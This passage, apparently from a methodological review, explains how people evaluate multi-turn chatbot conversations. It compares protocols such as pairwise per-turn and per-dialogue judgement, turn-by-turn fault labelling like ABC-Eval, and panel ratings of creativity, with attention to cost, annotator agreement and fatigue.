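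The shared history introduces its own bias, because each model has to continue replies that another model wrote. Liu and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the bot whose reply had just won, but their bots were all built on GPT-2, a model from 2019. Newer models' performance can change when they continue another model's replies. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write the early replies and another write the last, then scored the result automatically. On a three-turn instruction-following test, GPT-5-nano succeeded 13 percentage points more often after Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies than after its own, while Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded about 8 points less often after GPT-5-nano's replies than after its own. The effect was statistically significant in only 18 of 72 combinations.

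Weaker models may gain most from a shared history. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a series of linked shopping tasks. A small model scored about 35 points higher when it took over from a larger one than when it had done the earlier tasks itself. The original gap between the two models was nearly 50 points. In one example, the small model copied the larger model's more detailed search queries. Stronger models that took over from weaker ones generally did worse. Shopping tasks differ from chat, but the earlier replies in a shared chat history are the ones people liked best, so a weak model has good examples to follow. Sharing a history therefore probably makes models look more alike than they are.

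With parallel histories, B's history keeps its sponsored walk. The parent next asks both models how to run the quiz, though B never mentioned one. B may handle this well, or it may waste half its reply trying to combine a quiz with a walk. The third message, about teams in the hall, fits B's conversation only if B's second reply happened to include teams. The parent could write vaguer messages that fit both models ("tell me more about your idea"), but then the conversation would no longer be natural.

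Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, chose parallel histories for HUMAINE, a large study with recruited panels. Participants typed into a single box, and each message went to both models. The researchers rejected independent conversations because these can diverge until a fair comparison is impossible. If one model gives a short factual answer and the other a long tutorial, the user will ask different follow-up questions. Parallel histories prevent this by keeping the user's messages the same, but from the second message on, the models answer in different contexts because their earlier replies differ.

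A model's earlier replies in a conversation can affect the result. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed users' messages from finished conversations, replacing the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". This raised scores by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also examined 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole request at once. Replacing one earlier reply improved the final result in 64% of these, although some of that gain came from running the model again. It is fair to judge a model on the effects of its own mistakes. But a user would normally notice and correct a mistake, and when two models have parallel histories, a correction meant for one also goes to the other, which may not need it.

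With independent conversations, the parent spends six turns with A on the quiz and six with B on the walk. After B's first reply, the parent asks about a safe route and then how many marshals to recruit. Both conversations now run naturally and each model can lead its own, which is why Google's educators spoke to their two tutors separately. But the parent's verdict now depends on the appeal and difficulty of the two events as well as the quality of the models. The parent may also give B better instructions after learning from the conversation with A.

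Averaging over many people and topics reduces this problem, as the stable rankings of Ji and colleagues suggest, as long as the topics don't depend on the model. If model A tends to steer users towards easy subjects, its average rating will benefit no matter how many people take part. Assigning the same scenario to both conversations, as in *LearnLM*, makes the comparison fairer. But participants acting out someone else's problem have no need of their own to judge by, so they lose much of their advantage over someone who only reads the conversation.

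## An experiment with five protocols on the same chatbots

Most studies collect judgements in only one way, so when two studies disagree about a pair of chatbots, it's hard to tell whether the judges, the conversations or the protocol caused the disagreement. Smith and colleagues tried five protocols on the same chatbots to see which was best for detecting differences between them, a property they call sensitivity.

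### The set-up

All four chatbots were versions of Blender. The main version has 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It was trained first on Reddit discussions and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on smaller, purpose-built sets of conversations. Its replies must be at least 20 word-pieces long. The other three versions each differ from it in one way. One has no minimum length, one has only 90 million parameters, and one was not fine-tuned. Roller and colleagues had measured an average of 21.3 word-pieces per reply with the minimum and 9.5 without it.

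Smith and colleagues compared the main version with each of the others, using these protocols:

| Protocol | What the worker does |
|---|---|
| Single-model per-turn | Chats with one bot and marks whether each reply is engaging, human-like or interesting |
| Single-model per-dialogue | Rates that same chat from 1 to 5 at the end |
| Pairwise per-turn | Chats, and after each message picks the better of two bots' replies |
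| Pairwise per-dialogue | Reads two finished chats between people and bots, and picks the better bot |
| Pairwise self-chat | Does the same with chats in which each bot talked to itself |

The pairwise per-turn protocol uses a shared history, and the last two protocols follow *ACUTE-EVAL*.

In the live chats, the worker played a character described in two sentences. The first message was always "Hi!", and the chat ended after six messages from each side. Workers answered three questions: which bot they would prefer for a long conversation, which sounded more human, and which was more interesting. The researchers excluded workers who failed a check in either per-turn task, for instance by writing fewer than three words per message on average, from the results of all five protocols. Otherwise, one protocol might have looked better just because its workers were more careful. Single-model scores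 varied so much from day to day that the researchers had to collect them for all four bots at the same time.

The pairwise protocols took an average of 5.7 hours (per-turn) and 6.0 hours (per-dialogue) of paid work for each pair of bots and each question. The two single-model protocols together took 4.4 hours per bot for all three questions. Comparing two bots on every question took about 17 hours with the pairwise per-turn protocol, 18 with the pairwise per-dialogue protocol, and nine with the two single-model protocols together.

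### The win rates

The table gives the main version's win rate on the preference question. For the single-model protocols, Smith and colleagues repeatedly drew ratings of the two bots at random and counted how often the main version's were higher.

| Protocol | Length | Size | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise per-turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Pairwise per-dialogue | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Pairwise self-chat | 82% | 55% | 66% |
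| Single-model per-turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Single-model per-dialogue | 58% | 60% | 71% |

When the bots differed in reply length, the pairwise protocols found a much larger preference. The two versions scored almost the same, 4.19 and 4.02, on the five-point scale, where workers saw one bot at a time. Smith and colleagues suggest that workers notice a difference in length more easily when the replies are side by side. The workers' written reasons are consistent with this. Those who picked the version with longer replies used words like "detailed" and "information", and those who picked the other used "simple", "short" and "direct".

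The bot without fine-tuning often gave replies that made little sense in context. In the pairwise per-turn protocol, workers see such a reply next to a sensible one, just after typing the message themselves. Workers who read a finished chat didn't write the message, and those who rate a single bot have no better reply to compare. The gap between protocols was even wider on which bot sounded more human. The fine-tuned version won 93% per turn but only 54% when workers read whole chats between bots and people. A team that had used only the whole-chat protocol could have concluded that fine-tuning hardly mattered.

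For models that differ in size, Smith and colleagues argue that subtle differences show up more clearly over a whole conversation. The preference results support this only weakly, because the single-model per-turn figure (59%) is almost the same as the per-dialogue one (60%). An older experiment, in *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), supports the general idea better. Judges compared two systems, one of which had learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score. That system won 40% of comparisons and lost 36% when judges read single replies, but won 72% and lost 12% when they read simulated five-turn conversations.

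### Counting the turns

The 93% for fine-tuning is partly a product of how Smith and colleagues counted. Suppose a worker prefers model A's reply on x turns and model B's on y turns. There are at least three ways to turn this into a win rate for A:

- The linear rate is x / (x + y).
- The squared rate is x² / (x² + y²).
- Under winner-takes-all, whichever model won more turns gets the whole conversation.

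If A wins four turns out of six, its linear rate is 4/6, or 67%. Its squared rate is 16 / (16 + 4), or 80%, and its winner-takes-all rate is 100%. The researchers then average each rate over all conversations.

On the fine-tuning pair, the linear rate over all six turns was 80%. Leaving out the first turn raised it to 82%, squaring raised it to 88%, and winner-takes-all gave the 93% in the table. Most of that rise is arithmetic, since a model that wins each turn with a probability of 82%, independently of the others, will win at least three turns out of five about 96% of the time. Smith and colleagues chose the version of the count that separated the bots most. There is no such choice with whole-conversation judgements, so the original 80% is a fairer comparison with their 70%.

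Winner-takes-all can raise the win rate and still weaken the evidence, because it reduces the number of results. In a study of 40 conversations with five counted turns each, the length pair's linear rate of 67% would mean 134 wins in 200 votes. If the bots were equally good and the votes independent, a split that lopsided would occur about twice in a million studies. The pair's winner-takes-all rate of 74% would mean about 30 wins in 40 conversations, which would occur about twice in a thousand studies.

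The linear count somewhat overstates the evidence, though, because a worker who likes long replies may choose the longer one five times in a row.

For this reason, the hours of work needed to reach a significant result are a better basis for comparing protocols than win rates, because they reflect both the size of the preference and the work needed to detect it. Smith and colleagues estimated these hours, including the time to train workers, and found that the hours roughly followed the pattern of the win rates. For the pairwise per-turn protocol, they went back to counting individual turns because winner-takes-all needed more conversations. Their test treated those turns as independent, which probably makes the protocol look faster than it is.

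They split the work into 45-minute blocks and measured how much the win rate varied between blocks. Dividing a win rate's distance from 50% by its standard deviation across blocks gives a rough measure of how large the preference is relative to the noise in a fixed amount of time.

| Protocol | Length | Size | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise per-turn, linear | 1.7 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Pairwise self-chat | 3.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
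| Single-model per-dialogue | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

These figures are approximate because the published variation is an average over the three questions. For fine-tuning, choosing turn by turn and comparing self-chats are nearly equal per hour of work, although their win rates of 93% and 66% suggest that choosing turn by turn is far better. Comparing self-chats is clearly better for length, and no protocol does well on size.

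Smith and colleagues also tried mixing protocols. With one pairwise per-turn rating for every five self-chat ratings, the win rates were 80% for length, 54% for size and 69% for fine-tuning, close to those from self-chat alone. A weighted average of the two single-model ratings worked slightly better than the final rating alone, as long as the final rating had five or ten times the weight.

### Early and late turns

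The first turn distinguishes the bots poorly. On the preference question, the fine-tuned version won 70% of first turns and 89% of sixth turns. When the main version was compared with the small one, it won only 26% of first turns, apparently because the small version opened with "Hi" or "Hello" much more often. The main version won 56% of second turns. There were only about 40 votes per turn, so chance can easily move a single figure by 15 points, but 26% is too low to be due to chance alone.

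Smith and colleagues offer two explanations for the better results later in the conversation. Greetings may give workers little to judge, which is reason enough to leave them out of the count. Or a bot's advantages may build up and influence later choices, in which case a vote on the sixth reply would partly reflect the five before it.

Later turns also had more influence on the final rating. When Smith and colleagues used the per-turn marks to predict the score out of five, the marks for later replies generally had larger coefficients. They read this as a possible recency effect in workers' memory. But if early replies are mostly pleasantries, they should have little influence on the rating even if workers remember them perfectly. Workers had also marked the last reply just before giving the final score, and may have wanted the two to match. A cleaner test would put the same bad reply at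 the beginning, middle or end of a conversation.

Research on newer chatbots hasn't settled the matter. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people discussed emotional topics with a chatbot and then reported how happy they felt. The tone of a participant's first message predicted happiness most strongly, followed by the tone of the last, while the effect of the middle messages was not significant. Heffner and colleagues interpret this as both primacy and recency. However, participants wrote their first message before the chatbot had written anything, so its tone depended largely on the topic, such as gratitude or depression. The result is therefore not evidence that people give extra weight to a chatbot's first reply.

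How one part of a conversation follows from another may matter more than the position of each turn alone. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, analysed about 2,100 conversations that participants had rated for satisfaction. Satisfaction was highest when a poor start led into a stable conversation, while a good start followed by abrupt changes of topic was associated with frustration. A fixed weight for each turn can't capture this. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), which uses a language model as the judge, cites Gooding and Grefenstette for the view that early turns count disproportionately. Yet its formula gives the first two turns a weight of 0.10 each and divides the remaining 0.80 equally among the later turns. Every turn therefore has the same weight in a ten-turn conversation, and in a six-turn one each early turn has half the weight of a later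 one.

### Was the expected winner really better?

Smith and colleagues treat a higher win rate for the main version as a sign of a more sensitive protocol, which assumes that the main version really is better. That assumption is safe for fine-tuning, because the other bot's replies often made no sense, but less safe for size. In self-chats that Roller and colleagues had run earlier, the main version beat the small one by 57% to 43%, which was not significant. They also found that an even larger Blender, with 9.4 billion parameters, lost to the main version 56% of the time, so more parameters don't guarantee a more engaging bot.

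The length pair is the most doubtful case. If people notice length mainly when they see two replies side by side, the pairwise protocols may be measuring an effect of the display. Chatbot users normally see one reply at a time, so the 55% to 58% from the single-model protocols could be closer to their experience. The pairwise protocols' greater sensitivity to length would then be a flaw that some public voting sites now try to correct for.

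Three pairs are also very few to base a general rule on, and Smith and colleagues say that their advice on which protocol to use would need testing on many more. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation* (2024) still presents part of this advice as general guidance, recommending that researchers compare whole conversations when differences emerge only over several turns.

### Later comparisons of protocols

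*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022), the closest follow-up, reached a different result. Students held 400 conversations of about 30 messages each with four chatbots. Outside judges then rated every reply, rated whole conversations, or compared two conversations side by side, judging eight qualities with each method. With six pairs of bots, each method could show up to 48 significant differences. Rating every reply showed 26, rating whole conversations showed 18, and comparing conversations showed six.

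The comparisons were at a disadvantage, however, because there were only 32 per pair of bots. Even without ties, a bot needs to win 23 of 32 (72%) for a significant result, and few of the preferences that Smith and colleagues measured would have met that threshold. Finch and colleagues gave each method the same number of conversations, even though rating every reply took a median of 19.9 minutes per conversation, against 4.4 for comparing and 2.8 for a single overall rating. They conclude that the overall rating may be the most cost-effective way to measure general quality. They left out the pairwise per-turn protocol because it requires both bots to reply to the same conversation history, which separate conversations with real people don't provide.

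The choice of judges also affects how the protocols compare. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) compares judgments of conversations from the same collection by four groups: the students who had held them, other students, crowdworkers and chatbot developers. The measured gaps between bots varied less across groups with Likert ratings than with pairwise choices. The developers stood out most, generally finding larger differences between the bots than the other groups did. Only three developers took part, so this could reflect individual taste as much as expertise.

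A more recent experiment had the same people use two protocols. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, showed 38 participants a negotiation exercise in which each reply came in two versions, one by a human writer and one by a fine-tuned Llama 3. Participants chose the better version at each turn and later rated both. In 20 of the 23 turns, a majority preferred the human's version. The ratings showed no significant difference between human and model on five of six measures, including overall quality, and the model scored higher on the sixth, use of background knowledge.

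The two protocols also gave different results for change over time. The model's ratings fell significantly relative to the human's as the dialogue went on, but the choices showed no significant trend. This may be partly because the test for a trend in the ratings used 874 individual scores, while the test on the choices used just 23 percentages, one per turn. Lu and colleagues also tested for the overall difference and the trend in a single analysis, so depending on how they numbered the turns, their finding of "no difference" may describe the start of the dialogue more than its average.

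No published study appears to have repeated the five-way comparison with chat models from 2025 or 2026, although Smith and colleagues released their code and settings. *Prompted LLMs as Chatbot Modules for Long Open-domain Conversation* (2023) used several of their protocols but didn't compare them. *HEART* collected 42,000 comparisons of emotional-support replies, all with one pairwise protocol. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* compared pairwise choices with single ratings in 2026, but for images. Some annotators in that study gave the highest or lowest score to 10% of the images and others to 81%, which suggests that differences in how people use rating scales remain a problem.

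The 2022 results may not carry over to current models. The per-turn choices did best against a bot that often wrote nonsense, which current models rarely do. Replies are also much longer now. A worker in the 2022 experiment could compare two replies of about 20 word-pieces at a glance, but choosing at every turn between two replies as long as those of the *LearnLM* tutors would take far more reading.

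## Labelling coherence turn by turn in long dialogues

Asking annotators to choose the better reply at every turn shows where a chatbot went wrong, but not what it did wrong. An annotator may have spotted a contradiction or simply preferred a longer answer. Some researchers therefore ask annotators to mark specific faults in each reply. Coherence, or how well a reply fits what came before, suits this approach because an annotator can often point to the earlier message that a reply conflicts with.

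### The parts of coherence

Vague questions about single turns get inconsistent answers. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), annotators graded how natural 421 user messages were, and kappa was only 0.057 even after the researchers merged the grades into two. Most messages seemed natural to most annotators, which by itself pushes kappa down. But the share of messages that an annotator called natural ranged from 11.9% to 100%, so they were applying different standards.

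Coherence can be divided into narrower questions:

| Part | Fault to mark | Text to check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The reply doesn't address the last message | The last message |
| Self-contradiction | It conflicts with something the model wrote earlier | The model's earlier replies |
| Contradiction of the user | It gets wrong something the user wrote | The user's earlier messages |
| Forgetting | It ignores an instruction or fact that still applies | The whole conversation |
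| Repetition | It repeats earlier material for no purpose | The model's earlier replies |
| Unexplained change | The topic or style shifts for no apparent reason | The last few turns |

Each part needs exceptions. Openly correcting an earlier mistake isn't a contradiction, and repeating a point to clarify it isn't a fault. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) uses a similar list for an automatic evaluator. It separates direct contradictions from changed numbers and reversed relations, such as "increases" becoming "decreases". It also includes "silent forgetting", in which the model drops an earlier constraint without acknowledging it. This is especially easy to miss because the reply may look fine unless the annotator remembers the constraint.

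Forgetting also seems to matter more as conversations get longer. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) sorted a model's errors in customer-service dialogues by cause. Failure to recall earlier information accounted for 23.5% of errors at 8 turns and 35.9% at 32. These are shares of errors, so they don't show how much more often the model failed overall.

### One broken constraint, three records

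Suppose the parent planning the school fundraiser opens a baking assistant, which greets them at turn 1. At turn 2, the parent asks for cakes for a bake sale and says the school bans nuts. The assistant suggests five suitable cakes at turn 3 and, when asked, gives a recipe for the lemon one at turn 5. At turn 7, it works out quantities for 100 people. At turn 9, it answers a question about prices, then prints the whole lemon cake recipe again. The parent asks for another cake, without flour, and at turn 11 the assistant gives a clear recipe for an orange cake made with ground almonds. The parent says thank you at turn 12.

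| Method | What it would probably record |
|---|---|
| Rating of the last reply | 5 out of 5, for a clear recipe with no flour |
| Overall rating | 4 out of 5 if the annotator missed the almonds, perhaps 2 if not |
| Turn-by-turn labels | Repetition at turn 9, forgotten instruction at turn 11 |

The last reply looks fine by itself, as the plan for the oversold quiz night did, and even the parent who set the rule didn't notice the problem. A rater can take the ban into account in an overall rating, but a 4 wouldn't show whether they lowered the score for the repeated recipe or for a missed allergy risk.

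The labels identify both faults but don't show which is worse. Six yes-or-no questions about each of the assistant's six replies produce 36 answers, two of them "yes". Repetition and forgetting each affect one reply in six, although only the forgetting could put a child in hospital. A study of this kind needs a separate rating for severity. Its instructions must also specify whether the almonds count as forgetting, contradicting the user, or both. Otherwise, two annotators who noticed the same mistake could appear to disagree.

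### Yes-or-no labels in ABC-Eval

Finch and colleagues developed a labelling method called ABC-Eval and tested it on the 400 student conversations from their comparison of protocols. For every chatbot reply, annotators recorded which of 16 behaviours it showed. A bot's result for each behaviour is the share of its replies that show it. Learning that a bot contradicts itself in 5% of its replies, for example, is easier to interpret than an average consistency score of 3.8.

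Annotators applied the 16 labels in eight separate tasks. One task covered self-contradiction, contradiction of the user and repetition, and another covered ignoring the user, irrelevance, following up and changing topic. Before starting a task, annotators labelled three practice conversations and saw the correct answers, with explanations, after each. To qualify for most tasks, they had to make mistakes on fewer than three turns of the last practice conversation.

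That requirement limited who could do the work. In a two-week trial on five conversations, only experienced annotators from a specialist company, SurgeHQ, completed all eight tasks. Too few students took part, and too many Amazon Mechanical Turk workers failed the training. The SurgeHQ annotators also earned twice as much per hour.

Early trials grouped the labels into three tasks of four to nine labels each. Agreement was only 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and annotators complained about having too many labels to keep in mind. With no more than four labels per task, alpha rose to 0.49, but much of that rise came from a change of annotators. Among graduate students alone, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50. This is weak evidence for smaller tasks, because there were only four students and they labelled only a handful of conversations.

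In the main study, annotators generally agreed more on the labels than on ratings or comparisons. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) reports figures for 1,634 replies that the annotators labelled twice. "Overlap" in the table is the F1 score, roughly the chance that a reply marked in one round was also marked in the other. The kappas are calculated from the other columns.

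| Label | Replies marked per round | Agreement | Overlap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the user | 170 | 92.0% | 61.6% | 0.57 |
| Repeats itself | 129 | 93.5% | 58.7% | 0.55 |
| Irrelevant | 261 | 85.4% | 54.3% | 0.46 |
| Contradicts the user | 151 | 90.5% | 48.8% | 0.44 |
| Contradicts itself | 101 | 93.1% | 44.3% | 0.41 |

The figures in the agreement column are high mainly because most replies have no fault to mark. For self-contradiction, each round produced about 101 marks, but only about 45 replies were marked in both rounds. A single annotator's list of contradictions is therefore an unreliable way to identify the faulty replies in a conversation, even if the totals are useful for comparing bots.

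Finch and colleagues then used the labels to predict overall quality, as judged by the students who had held the conversations, so nobody supplied both the labels and the quality scores. Labels for poor empathy, irrelevance, ignoring the user, self-contradiction, repetition and violations of common sense were all substantially related to quality, and common-sense violations were among the strongest predictors. Accurate use of facts was barely related to quality. The labels in these groups generally predicted quality better than ratings or comparisons of similar qualities, and the full set of labels explained more of the variation than either alternative.

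The labels separated bots better than ratings or comparisons for some faults but not others. Labelling self-contradiction revealed significant differences in five of the six pairs of bots, against two for ratings of consistency and one for comparisons. But labelling contradictions of the user revealed only one, and the labels for relevance did no better than ratings of relevance. With only four bots, some of this could be due to which faults they happened to share. The predictions also depend on how often faults occur. Contradictions and repetition appeared in about 5% of these bots' replies, and a fault that almost never appears in a newer model's replies can't explain much about its users' satisfaction.

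### UPHELD and the human-written reply

A newer dataset, UPHELD, takes a different approach to consistency. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, professional scriptwriters wrote conversations about everyday tasks, such as choosing a phone or planning a trip. The researchers repeatedly cut a conversation short, hid the writer's next message and had a model write one instead. Five annotators then read the conversation so far and both versions of the next message, without knowing where either came from. They answered three questions:

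- Does the content match? (five levels)
- Does the style match? (three levels)
- Is the model's message a reasonable way to continue? (yes or no)

Only the last question is about whether the model's message fits the conversation. The other two measure how closely it resembles what the writer wrote. A message could score badly on content because it includes a sensible question that the writer hadn't thought of. The researchers argue that this is rare, since the conversations have practical goals. GPT-4o wrote two continuations of the same UPHELD conversation and judged their content similar 93% of the time, against 74% for open-ended questions. But two answers from one model are likely to share that model's tendencies, so this doesn't show that two people would write the same thing.

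The paper's summary lists more than 30,000 human-written turns, but its data section reports 800 conversations with 9,203 turns, and 30,715 sets of labels, each from five annotators. The summary's figure therefore seems to be the number of judged messages. Average kappa was 0.33, and all five annotators agreed in about a quarter of cases.

Every real model wrote a reasonable continuation more than 80% of the time, so the question closest to coherence barely distinguished them. The questions about matching content and style distinguished them more clearly. A version of Llama 3.1 trained on other conversations from the project scored about 40% higher on both than the older base models, and about as high as GPT-5. This shows that the model learned to write like the scriptwriters, but not that it could keep track of a conversation.

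GPT-3.5 also scored higher than the newer GPT-4o. The researchers examined 60 turns and attributed the difference to GPT-4o's wordier, less engaging style. The scoring rules probably contributed, since they capped the content score at 3 out of 5 when the model's message contained everything in the writer's but was wordier or more detailed.

The conversations average 11.29 turns, and the researchers defend this length by claiming that real dialogue rarely exceeds 20 turns. Their evidence is that older collections of conversations between people average 9.3 turns, but an average doesn't show how many conversations are much longer. The paper's text also gives 21 turns as the maximum for one collection, Topical-Chat, while a table lists 21.9 as its average. The length of such conversations depends on what the collectors asked for, and people may talk longer to a chat model than to a stranger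 in a study. The claim is therefore a poor reason to leave long chats out of an evaluation.

UPHELD provides little evidence about memory across long dialogues. Annotators read an average of 560 characters of history, or around 100 words. People had also written all the earlier turns, so the models had no previous replies of their own to contradict.

### Late replies and single prompts

A model's reply late in a conversation might be worse because the request is hard or because of the earlier turns. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by giving a model the same request twice, once by itself and once at the end of a conversation of up to eight user messages. If the model's late replies win fewer than half of the comparisons with its own stand-alone replies, the earlier turns appear to have made its replies worse.

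Nine of the ten models fell below 50%, and the exception was a small Qwen model, at 53.2%. GPT-5.2 won 47.6%, GPT-4.1 42.0% and GPT-5 Chat 40.2%. Training an early version of the open model Olmo 3 on 10,000 artificial conversations raised its result from 30.1% to 42.9%.

GPT-4.1 gave all these verdicts, and people worked only on the test material. The researchers read more than 200 real conversations to see how users behave, then inspected 64 turns that GPT-4.1 had flagged as faulty, rewriting 22 and removing 39. They also checked a random sample of 100 finished conversations. So the study contains no evidence that human readers would find the late replies worse.

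Length could explain part of the gap. A late reply can reasonably be shorter if earlier replies covered some of the material, and this comparison didn't correct for length. Graf and colleagues also ran a length-corrected version, which compared both kinds of reply with GPT-4's stand-alone answers. In that version, seven of the ten models scored within 2.5 percentage points of their single-prompt result. They argue that this version mostly reflects a model's general ability, which could hide a real decline. Having people compare a few hundred pairs of replies would help settle the question, and would be fairly cheap because each pair answers the same message.

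However, the design wouldn't detect the almonds, because every final request is complete in itself and the model never needs to remember an earlier instruction. A version of the bake sale test with human annotators would have to repeat "no nuts" in the stand-alone request and show annotators the ban when they judged the late reply.

### The time it takes to read

Twenty model replies of 250 words each add up to 5,000 words, which take about 21 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, an ordinary adult reading speed. Comparing two conversations of this length takes about 42 minutes, not counting the user's messages, any rereading or answering questions.

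Turn-by-turn labelling can take much longer, depending on how researchers divide the work. In ABC-Eval, a different annotator could do each of the eight tasks, so every conversation needed up to eight readings. This was affordable with short replies: the final set of labels took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation in total. Eight readings of the 5,000-word conversation would take nearly three hours. If, as in UPHELD, the annotator of each reply starts from the beginning of the conversation, the total is

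250 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 52,500 words

or about 3 hours 40 minutes for one set of labels. One annotator working straight through avoids most of this, but has to remember the earlier turns. Twenty replies also form 190 pairs that could contradict each other, far more than anyone will check deliberately.

Annotators differ in how fast and how closely they read. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each rated 60 pairs of stories of roughly 500 words on six dimensions. Reading a pair at 240 words a minute would take just over four minutes, and the median time per pair, including the ratings, was 5.2 minutes. The slowest annotator's median was about seven minutes and the fastest's was 108 seconds, which implies at least 550 words a minute. The researchers kept the data from a notably fast annotator, a professional reader who worked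 at a steady pace and whose answers didn't distort the result. Keeping such data may be reasonable when annotators judge a story overall, but it would be riskier when they have to find one ingredient that conflicts with a sentence nine turns earlier.

### Fatigue, missed errors and possible aids

The ABC-Eval figures suggest that annotators miss many faults even in short conversations. If every mark for self-contradiction was correct and annotators missed faults independently, each round found only about 44% of the contradictions. Some marks were probably wrong, so the true share may be higher, but one pass by one person clearly doesn't find them all.

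Long sessions may make this worse. In *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (2025), untrained annotators described images in ten-minute rounds and slowed by more than a third in the fourth round. A 42-minute pair of conversations would run past that point, although describing images is a different kind of work.

Agreement can also decline over weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. A variant of kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, and two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. This looks like fatigue, but the later batches also coincided with university deadlines, and the students were labelling the same tweets days or weeks apart. For tweets that all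 three labelled within a minute, kappa was 0.98. Such close agreement might mean that they were working side by side, which would have inflated the early figures.

A second reading is a simple way to find missed errors, though it means going through the full text again. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), annotators reviewed professional-style error markings of translations in a second round, and the number of marked errors rose even when they were checking their own work.

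Automatically highlighting possible faults could save annotators time, but it may also lead them to overlook faults the machine missed. In the same translation study, people's first pass found 2.7 times as many errors as automatic systems did, and annotators who started from the automatic marks had to mark far more additional errors than those who started from a person's marks. They would have missed these errors if they had looked only at the highlighted passages.

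Splitting replies into single statements makes each judgement easier. In *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), three annotators checked individual statements against longer answers and reached a kappa of 0.62. But 100 dialogues produced 1,687 items, so the annotators made over 5,000 judgements in total.

Other researchers use models to do the labelling. In 2023, Finch, Paek and Choi paid about two cents for GPT-3.5 to label one behaviour in a conversation, while a person cost 29 cents to $1.96. GPT-3.5's labels for self-contradiction overlapped with people's by only 20.7%, less than half the overlap between people, though that result is far too old to apply to current models. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to tag each turn, supervised by the researchers, because thorough human review of a transcript can require extensive research. The two models disagreed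 in only 6% of cases under the best procedure, though models that agree can make the same mistakes, as people can.

A more modest aid for the bake sale dialogue would be to show the parent's rules beside every later reply. An annotator who sees "no nuts" next to a recipe with ground almonds is unlikely to miss the conflict. But someone has to compile the list from the conversation first, and annotators may stop looking for rules that aren't on it.

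## Panels rating brainstormed ideas

Researchers ask several people to rate how creative a fundraiser idea is and average their scores, because nothing in the conversation can settle the question. An annotator checking whether a recipe breaks a ban on nuts, by contrast, can look back at the ban.

### The Consensual Assessment Technique

The best-known method is the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile described in 1982. It treats a piece of work as creative if people who know the field, judging separately, agree that it is. If the ideas are for school fundraisers, the judges might be people who have organised several. They receive no definition of creativity and no training in recognising it. Each judge sees the ideas in a different random order and rates them relative to one another. Judges usually rate other qualities too, such as technical skill, so that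 the researcher can check whether they simply rated well-made work as creative. If the judges agree well enough, the researcher averages their scores.

Judges work alone because one confident judge could sway the others, and their agreement would then mean little. Each judge sees the ideas in a different random order, so that no idea always follows a brilliant one. The researcher doesn't define creativity for the judges, which keeps the researcher's theory out of the scores but also lets judges count qualities the researcher would rather exclude.

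*Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 26 standards that people use to judge creativity, including brand prestige and fashionability as well as novelty and usefulness. In one experiment, 1,195 people each rated the creativity of one of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some also read a sentence about the product's context, and sentences about its brand, mass-market position or fashionability significantly raised the ratings. Knowing that an idea came from a chat model could sway judges in a similar way, so panels comparing human and AI ideas should not know who wrote them.

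Researchers often adapt the technique. For another experiment, Lyu and colleagues had three trained evaluators rate 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water, then averaged each idea's three scores.

### Why average several judges

As with ratings of chatbots, averaging cancels out some of the differences in judges' strictness, taste and attention. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much steadier the result becomes. If one judge's scores have reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability

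R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability here means the correlation to expect between the average scores of two separate panels of the same size.

Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, recruited 1,002 online adults to rate 2,800 product ideas, with about ten people rating each idea. They repeatedly split each idea's raters into two groups and compared the groups' average ratings. The table's column for ten raters shows their results, and the other columns are calculated from the formula.

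| Question | 1 rater | 3 raters | About 10 raters | 20 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Feasibility | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Utility | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Worth investing in | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

One person's opinion on whether an idea deserves investment barely predicts another person's. A panel of ten gives a usable score for originality but only a rough one for investment. The number of judges should therefore depend on the question, with the most judges for broad questions such as whether an idea deserves investment.

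### Why rate novelty and usefulness separately

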